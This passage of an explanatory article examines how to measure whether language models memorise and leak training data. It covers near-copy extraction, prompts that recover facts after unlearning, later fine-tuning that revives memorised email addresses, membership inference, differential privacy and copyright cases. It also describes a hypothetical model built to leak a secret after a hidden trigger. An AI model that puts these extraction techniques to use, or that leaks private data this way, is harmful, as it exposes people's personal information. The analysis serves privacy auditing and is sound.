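The most inclusive method finds about four times as many passages as the strictest. The looser criteria produced few chance matches, since the rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 unseen passages. A developer who uses a similarity score already accepts near copies, so the bottom row is the relevant one. In that row, a single greedy answer finds only 63% as many passages as the most inclusive method. Some of the passages it misses pose little risk in practice, since a probability of 0.1% means one match in 1,000 attempts on average.

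More than a trillion texts differ from a given 50-token passage by at most two substituted tokens, so the total probability of these near copies is hard to calculate. Estimating it by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead used a search that keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the completed texts that are near copies of the original.

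This works because a text with a probability of at least 0.1% can contain at most nine tokens that aren't the model's first choice. Each such token has a probability of at most 50%, so ten of them would bring the text's probability below 0.1%. The search may still drop some near copies, so 2.57% is a lower bound.

For the *Great Gatsby* passage with an exact-copy probability of 14.3%, the search found near copies with a total probability of 71.6%. It found 1,289 passages from the novel that Llama 2 70B could reproduce only as near copies under the sampling settings used. In one passage that the exact method missed, the near copies differed from the original in the spacing around a dash and had a probability of 77.7%.

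### Other ways of asking

Changing the question can matter as much as changing the decoding. Gupta and colleagues asked each of their models 40 questions in eight styles and used a second language model to rewrite the prompts that failed. For a model altered with the unlearning method NPO, the share of replies that counted as leaks ranged from 47.5% for multiple-choice questions to 87.5% for the most effective style. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that, with five unlearning methods, most of the tested models revealed more supposedly forgotten facts in response to questions that required several steps of reasoning than to direct questions.

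Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages. Only 33 of 1,116 replies counted as leaks. The rate was 10% for German and zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For this experiment, they counted a reply as a leak if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. If they compared the replies with the English training answers, the zeros may come from the score rather than the models, because a correct reply in Japanese would share almost no words with an English answer.

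### Facts a model has supposedly forgotten

A developer can train a model to decline certain questions or answer them wrongly. The similarity scores then fall, even if the model still holds the information.

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on all of TOFU, then applied four unlearning methods to the 40 pairs about the two authors. A standard measure called Forget Quality compares the result with a model that never trained on those authors. Three of the four methods scored above 0.91 out of a possible 1. But with prompts designed to get round the unlearning, 72.8% to 84.3% of replies counted as leaks, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

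These percentages probably overstate how much the models remembered. A leakage score of 0.2 is easy to reach on TOFU, where the untuned models averaged ROUGE-L recalls of 0.36 and 0.44. Since the judge's scores closely followed ROUGE-L, a model fine-tuned without the two authors might also pass 0.2 on many questions. Running the same prompts on such a model would show how many of the leaks were real.

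Some individual replies are much stronger evidence. After unlearning with NPO, one model reproduced a 27-word training answer about the influence of Abilov's parents word for word, which it could hardly have done by guessing.

Nonsensical answers can be misleading in the same way. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that gave meaningless replies to questions about postcodes and so received a perfect score for forgetting. A method that examined the model's token probabilities still recovered 97% of the postcodes. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppressed information from erased information.

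### Later training can bring memorised data back

A model may pass the test and then leak the same data after further training, even if that training contains nothing private. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained three chat models on 1,052 questions about facts such as the birthdays of little-known people, rewarding correct answers. Before and after this training, they asked the models for the email addresses of 200 employees of Enron, whose emails are public and appear in many training corpora. None of the addresses followed a common pattern, such as first name, full stop, last name.

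| Model | Addresses recovered before | Addresses recovered after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% | 12.9% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

DeepSeek's recovery rate more than doubled while its refusal rate stayed the same, so fewer refusals can't explain the increase. They may explain part of Qwen3.5's increase. The "after" figures come from each model's best checkpoint, so the increases look somewhat larger than they would at a typical checkpoint.

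To separate recall from guessing, Zhang and Mireshghallah added 100 decoys, which were invented employees with invented Enron addresses. Each address combined a fragment of the employee's name with a two-digit number. None of the addresses occurs in the Enron emails, so a model could produce one only by guessing. Recovery of the decoys stayed at zero throughout training.

This control is useful, but the decoys may be harder to guess than the real addresses, since nothing in a person's name suggests the two digits. The experimenters also asked DeepSeek to list any Enron addresses it knew. The number of real addresses it listed rose from 50 to 83, while the share of listed addresses that were real hardly changed, from 82.0% to 82.2%. That share would probably have fallen if the model had only started guessing more.

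The training method was GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that stored none of the planted secrets in Tan and colleagues' experiment. The two results are compatible, because GRPO may add little private data to a model and still make it easier to extract what the model memorised earlier.

In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with ordinary fine-tuning and controlled for guessing more directly. They trained models on names and email addresses from Enron, then on unrelated Wikipedia text, which made the addresses harder to recover. Finally, they fine-tuned the models briefly on addresses the models themselves had generated. The table shows how many of 100 target addresses GPT-2 Medium gave correctly.

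| Earlier training | Before the last fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Included the target addresses | 42 | 63 |
| Did not include them | 13 | 13 |

The second row shows that a model can guess 13 of the addresses, presumably from the names. Both rows use the same LoRA update, so if it had only taught the model what Enron addresses look like, the second model should have improved as well. The gain of 21 addresses therefore depends on the earlier exposure. In another version, the last fine-tuning used only people outside the dataset and included no target addresses, but recovery still rose to 57. Across six models, the main method added between 6 and 21 addresses.

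Recovery was much weaker when the link between a person and the answer was random, so an arbitrary extension such as 4471 may be harder to recover than an email address that resembles a name. The method also recovered almost nothing after unlearning with NPO. By contrast, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that two other unlearning methods reduced a model's accuracy on the targeted questions almost to chance, but more fine-tuning raised it again by 27 and 28 percentage points.

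After any further fine-tuning, the developer should repeat the test on the older training data too. If the developer publishes the weights, other people can train new versions that the developer will never see.

### Calibration does not count the misses

In *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a Levenshtein-based test to check whether models had already seen the exam questions. They say the test has "high precision but unknown recall", where recall is the share of memorised texts that the test finds. The high precision also needs checking, because they traced some high scores to standard medical terminology.

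Held-out questions can provide that check, but they contain no memorised pairs, so they can't show how many of those the test misses. For the internet provider's 500 tickets and a false-positive rate of 5%, very different situations lead to the same 60 flags:

| Tickets the model has memorised | Share of those that the test flags | Expected flags, including false ones |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 100% | 60 |
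| 100 | 40% | 60 |
| 350 | 15% | 60 |

The calibrated rate is 7% in all three cases. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but it can only increase misses. Planted records help a little, because the developer knows the model trained on them. But if the test fails to flag a planted record, the developer still can't tell whether the model never memorised it or memorised it and gave a different answer.

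## What a similar answer shows about leakage to outsiders

Missing a leak is one way to misjudge a model. Another is to assume that a stranger could obtain everything the developer finds. Suppose the router ticket clears the calibrated threshold and the reply contains Dana Whitlock's name and extension. Before a stranger could learn the extension from the model, three more things would have to be true:

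1. The stranger can write a prompt that brings out the answer.
2. The answer appears within a number of attempts that the stranger can afford.
3. The stranger can tell the right answer from wrong ones.

The similarity test bypasses all three, because the developer enters the exact training question and compares the reply with the training answer. A customer might also receive the extension without looking for it, and the test does not measure that either.

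### Knowing what to ask

Having the exact question helps more when the question is hard to guess. Many customers will have a router that shows a red light after an update, and some will describe it in nearly the same words as the ticket, so the developer has little advantage over them.

The advantage can also be small if the outsider knows the person. A patient's neighbour may know her name, her age and the week she went into hospital, and could perhaps use these to imitate the start of her record. But the training questions in Li and colleagues' hospital data also contain the patient's history and laboratory results. Anyone who could type in those details already has most of the private information and would learn only the diagnoses.

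Insiders have a very large advantage over outsiders when the prompt contains something that only insiders have. In one *TRAP* experiment, the model must name a diagnosis from an identifier such as ZYRA-4927. A hospital clerk with a list of identifiers could look up one patient after another. If each identifier is four random letters and four random digits, there are about 4.6 billion possible identifiers, so a stranger would hit one of 1,000 patients about once in 4.6 million guesses.

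In the audit by Noor and colleagues, the attacker knows all the text before the missing email address or phone number. In one example, that text asks readers to send feedback on a publication about radio wave distribution patterns. The test prompt also repeats the training instruction to complete the missing private field. When LLaMA reproduced every value that appeared 50 times, it was responding to a very well-informed attacker. Repetition in real data may make an attacker's job easier, though, because a phone number in 50 tickets usually follows 50 different questions, and any of them might lead the model to reveal it.

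A developer can estimate how much the exact question matters by asking for the same detail with less and less inside knowledge:

| Prompt | Who could write it |
|---|---|
| The exact training question | Someone who has the ticket |
| A new question that names the customer and the fault | An acquaintance or former employee |
| "Who can I ring about a router fault?" | Any customer |

If the extension appears in reply to the last prompt, the developer's advantage hardly matters.

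### Getting the answer within a realistic number of attempts

In July 2026, Cooper and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of *extractable memorisation*. A comparison with unseen text must support the claim that the model memorised the passage, and a fixed procedure must produce the passage with near certainty (95% probability in their calculations) within a realistic number of queries.

They applied this to *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. They moved through the novel in overlapping steps, gave the model 50 tokens at a time and computed the probability of the next 50. The conformal test doesn't apply because a single novel is not a random sample of texts. Instead, they ran the same procedure on a book by the same author that came out after the model's training cut-off. After removing quotations from older works, they used the highest probability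 in that book as the threshold, which was about $10^{-21}$ for this pair of books.

| Standard | Share of *The Da Vinci Code* |
|---|---|
| Memorised | 68.5% |
| Extractable verbatim within 100,000 queries | 12.3% |
| Extractable within 100,000 queries, allowing up to five token edits | 18.7% |

Sampling from the model would not reveal most of the memorised text in any practical amount of time. A passage at the threshold would take about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts, which at 1,000 queries a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. A passage needs a probability of at least 0.003% per attempt to appear within 100,000 queries.

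The 68.5% figure depends on a single comparison book and has no certified false-positive rate. However, it is not very sensitive to the threshold, because 55.6% of the novel still qualifies if the required probability is 100,000 times higher.

If a greedy reply is similar enough to the training answer to pass the calibrated threshold, anyone with the same question and settings can get it in one query. If the developer sampled 100 answers and one matched, each attempt has roughly a 1% chance of matching, and an outsider would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of getting a match.

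How many queries an outsider can realistically make depends on the product. If the provider's chatbot allows 50 messages a day per account, 100,000 queries would take one account five and a half years. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no such limit, and can also search for the most probable answers directly instead of sampling.

### Recognising the right answer

An outsider who samples 300 replies may see the extension 4471 in three of them and other extensions in the rest. The developer, who knows the secret, spots the three immediately. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) builds this difference into its definition of extraction. The attacker can send any number of prompts but must finish with a list of at most $m$ candidates, and succeeds only if the secret is on the list. The attacker's prompts and choices can't depend on the secret.

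How much this matters depends on whether the outsider can check a guess. They can check a phone extension by ringing it and seeing who answers, but a stranger's diagnosis is much harder to check. If the model gives the true diagnosis in 10% of replies and a more common one in 30%, an outsider who trusts the most frequent answer will be wrong. Greedy decoding returns only one answer, but the outsider still can't tell whether the model memorised it or made it up.

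### What comes out in ordinary use

Someone can also receive private text by accident. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an essay on copyright, includes intent in its definition of extraction. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), Lemley and Cooper call unintentional reproduction "regurgitation" and note that researchers have rarely studied how often it happens.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, first published in June 2026, compares what models can leak with what they tend to leak, called their propensity. It covers three models whose complete training data is public: Comma, OLMo 3 32B and DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further on mostly Danish text. The experimenters used several kinds of prompt, sampled 10,000 outputs for each and searched the whole training corpus for matches. They removed any everyday or related sentence that occurred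 in the corpus. They tested DFM Decoder on both its Danish and its English data, so each range in the table covers four combinations of model and corpus.

| Prompt | Outputs with a run of at least 50 training tokens |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| A sentence similar to the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9% to 41.4% |

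The models copied far less when prompted with ordinary sentences than with the openings of training documents. But with no prompt, they copied about as much as with those openings, or more, in three of the four combinations. The exception was DFM Decoder on the English corpus, at 1.9%, because it mostly wrote in Danish when it had no prompt.

To compare the two kinds of prompt, the study divides the rate in the ordinary setting by the sum of both rates:

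$$\frac{f_{\text{ordinary}}}{f_{\text{ordinary}}+f_{\text{attack}}}$$

A score of 0.5 means the model copies equally often in both settings. For long matches, OLMo 3 scored 0.82 without a prompt, while the scores for the two kinds of sentence ranged from 0.04 to 0.22 across all models. The score is relative, so a model that leaks in 1% of outputs in both settings gets the same 0.5 as one that leaks in 40% in both.

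Most of the unprompted copying was harmless. Of 100 matching outputs from OLMo 3, 72 were code or coding exercises. Repeated text in the training corpus does not explain all of the copying. When the experimenters counted only text that occurs once in the corpus, Comma still copied a long run of text in 6.6% of unprompted outputs, compared with 5.1% when they supplied the opening of a training document.

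Even with such an opening, the models reproduced the next 50 tokens of that document in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs. Most of the long matches came from other documents. Similarly, a customer who asks a support chatbot about a router could receive part of someone else's ticket.

These models had no chat training, and the prompts were not real user requests, so the percentages do not apply to a fine-tuned chatbot. For a chatbot, the difference between ordinary use and the similarity test may well be smaller, because customers' questions resemble the training questions much more than everyday sentences resemble a web corpus. The developer can check this by running a month of real customer questions through the model and searching the replies for names and numbers from any training ticket.

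### Membership inference and differential privacy

Membership inference and differential privacy can answer questions that the similarity test can't. Differential privacy changes the training procedure to limit how much any single record can influence the model.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity test | The words the model actually produces for a given prompt | Other prompts, and records that the model memorised but did not output |
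| Membership inference | That a record influenced the model, even if no reply contains it | Whether an outsider can recover the content |
| Differential privacy | A limit that holds for every prompt and every attacker | Whether this particular model leaks, and how well it protects facts that many records share |

For membership inference, Savine uses the same likelihood ratio as Mireshghallah and colleagues, where $M$ is the fine-tuned model and the reference model $R$ is the untuned one:

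$$\mathrm{LR}(x)=\frac{P_R(x)}{P_M(x)}$$

The lower the ratio, the stronger the evidence that the model trained on the sample $x$. If the untuned model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and the fine-tuned model gives it 95%, the ratio is about 0.95, which is almost no evidence. If the untuned model gives the router answer a probability of one in a trillion and the fine-tuned model gives it 23%, the ratio is about $4\times10^{-12}$. The developer can set the cut-off with held-out tickets, as for similarity scores.

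Using the untuned model as the reference can mislead, because house style lowers the ratio even for tickets that weren't in the training data. *TRAP* divides the data into two halves, trains a model on each with the same procedure and compares the models token by token. Both models learn the house style, so it largely cancels out in the comparison. If Dana Whitlock's extension occurs in only one half, the model trained on that half might give "4471" a probability of 98%, while the other gives it 0.01%. This method finds the sensitive part of the answer without anyone having to mark it, but it requires a second round of training.

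Although the tester must already have the record, the result can be private information. If a model was trained only on patients of an addiction clinic, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person was a patient there.

Membership scores poorly predict what an outsider can extract. In one part of Noor and colleagues' audit, a recent attack scored above 0.96 for several models at distinguishing planted values from unseen ones, where 0.5 is chance. When they used the same kind of membership score to predict which planted values a model would output, the result was only 0.544 across the models and training methods in their main experiment. A simpler score, based only on how well the model predicts the value, reached 0.691.

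Che and colleagues prove that a model can give strong evidence that a text was in its training data even when nobody can reliably recover the text from it. For example, suppose a model trained on a ten-digit phone number gives, for each digit, a probability of 50% to the correct digit and 50% to one random decoy. An untrained model would give each digit 10%, so the true number is now almost ten million times as probable as before, which is a very strong membership signal. But $2^{10}=1{,}024$ numbers are equally likely, and even someone who can read the weights cannot tell which is real, so a single guess succeeds less than 0.1% of the time.

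They also construct the opposite case, a model that behaves exactly like the untuned one on the training text but outputs the secret after a hidden trigger phrase. Membership scores computed only on the training text do not detect this leak, and neither would a similarity test with the training question. Such a model requires someone who controls the training and wants to hide the leak, so it is a concern for a company that buys a fine-tuned model from a supplier, but much less so for a developer who checks their own work. It is not known whether ordinary training ever produces the phone-number case.

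Differential privacy does not depend on finding the right prompt. A training procedure $A$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$P[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that adding or removing one record hardly changes how likely training is to produce any particular model. The term $\delta$ allows a small probability that the limit on this change fails. Noor and colleagues used $\varepsilon=5$ and $\delta=0.00001$ in their main experiment. With $\varepsilon=5$, adding or removing one record could still make some outcomes about 148 ($e^5$) times as likely.

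Che and colleagues work out what this means for extraction. Let $\kappa$ be an attacker's best chance of guessing the secret if the record had not been in the training data. With $\delta=0$, the chance of extracting it is at most the smaller of $e^{\varepsilon}\kappa$ and $1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\kappa)$. For $\varepsilon=5$ and a single guess, the limits are:

| Secret | Chance of guessing it anyway | Highest possible chance of extraction |
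|---|---|---|
| A random ten-digit phone number | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 67 million |
| A random four-digit extension | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% |
| A diagnosis that 20% of such patients have | 20% | 99.5% |

The same setting that protects a phone number very well guarantees almost no protection for a common diagnosis. With the $\delta$ that Noor and colleagues used, the limit for the phone number rises to about 1 in 100,000. These limits describe the worst case, and actual leakage may be far lower.

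The guarantee also weakens when a secret appears in several records. If it appears in five, $\varepsilon=5$ effectively becomes 25, and the formula no longer gives a useful limit even for the phone number. The guarantee therefore does not explain why Noor and colleagues failed to extract even the values that appeared 50 times.

When differential privacy sets a low enough limit on each training example's influence to be useful, its protection covers paraphrased questions, repeated sampling and later fine-tuning on unrelated data, all of which can defeat a similarity test. However, it often makes the model worse. In the *TRAP* experiments, it reduced memorisation to the level of an untrained model only by sacrificing most of the benefit of fine-tuning. It also does not protect anything the model memorised before the private fine-tuning began.

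### Outputs as legal evidence

European privacy law also takes an outsider's knowledge and effort into account. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract the data from the model itself or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators should consider all the means people are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and any additional information available to them.

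If a model gave a customer's real phone number in reply to an ordinary question, that would therefore be strong evidence that the model is not anonymous. Flagging only a small share of answers is much weaker evidence that the model is anonymous, because the test usually tries only one prompt per record. The opinion also mentions resistance to membership inference and to attacks that reconstruct training data.

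In copyright cases, outputs can serve as evidence of what the model contains. On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. The court compared ChatGPT's outputs with protected song lyrics, concluded that texts that long and complex could not match by coincidence, and found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of the lyrics. This reasoning resembles a similarity test with a very high threshold. The judgment was under appeal when Lemley and Cooper wrote about it in 2026. An English court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in a case with different evidence.

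Lemley and Cooper write that no American court has yet decided whether a model is itself a copy of the works it memorised. They expect courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy only if extracting the work is straightforward. Both call this outcome unsatisfying as policy, though Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases.

Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the first Harry Potter novel from a short piece of its opening, so a court would probably find a copy in the model. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was also in the training data, but thousands of attempts did not reproduce any significant part of it. It is harder to decide whether a model contains a copy of a work that appears only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. If one output in 1,000 matches the book, it is hard to argue that the model contains a copy of that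 output but not of the other 999.

Lemley and Cooper also consider how much the user has to supply. Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet*, but only if someone types it in, so nobody would call Word a copy of the play. The same reasoning applies to the developer's advantage in a similarity test, because the more of the private information the prompt contains, the less the reply shows about what an outsider could learn.

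Some researchers argue that extraction depends too much on prompts to be evidence of what a model contains. Lemley and Cooper reply that a prompt affects whether memorised text becomes visible, not whether it is in the model. Their reply is convincing if the tester has ruled out that the model copied the text from the prompt or guessed it by chance, but a raw similarity score can't rule out either.

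Extraction does not settle every copyright question. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) treats whether outputs replace the original work in the market as a separate question from both memorisation and extraction.

Copyright and privacy also call for different comparisons. A reply can reveal private data, such as a customer's phone number, in a newly written sentence. Copying a published poem word for word may infringe copyright even though it reveals no private data.
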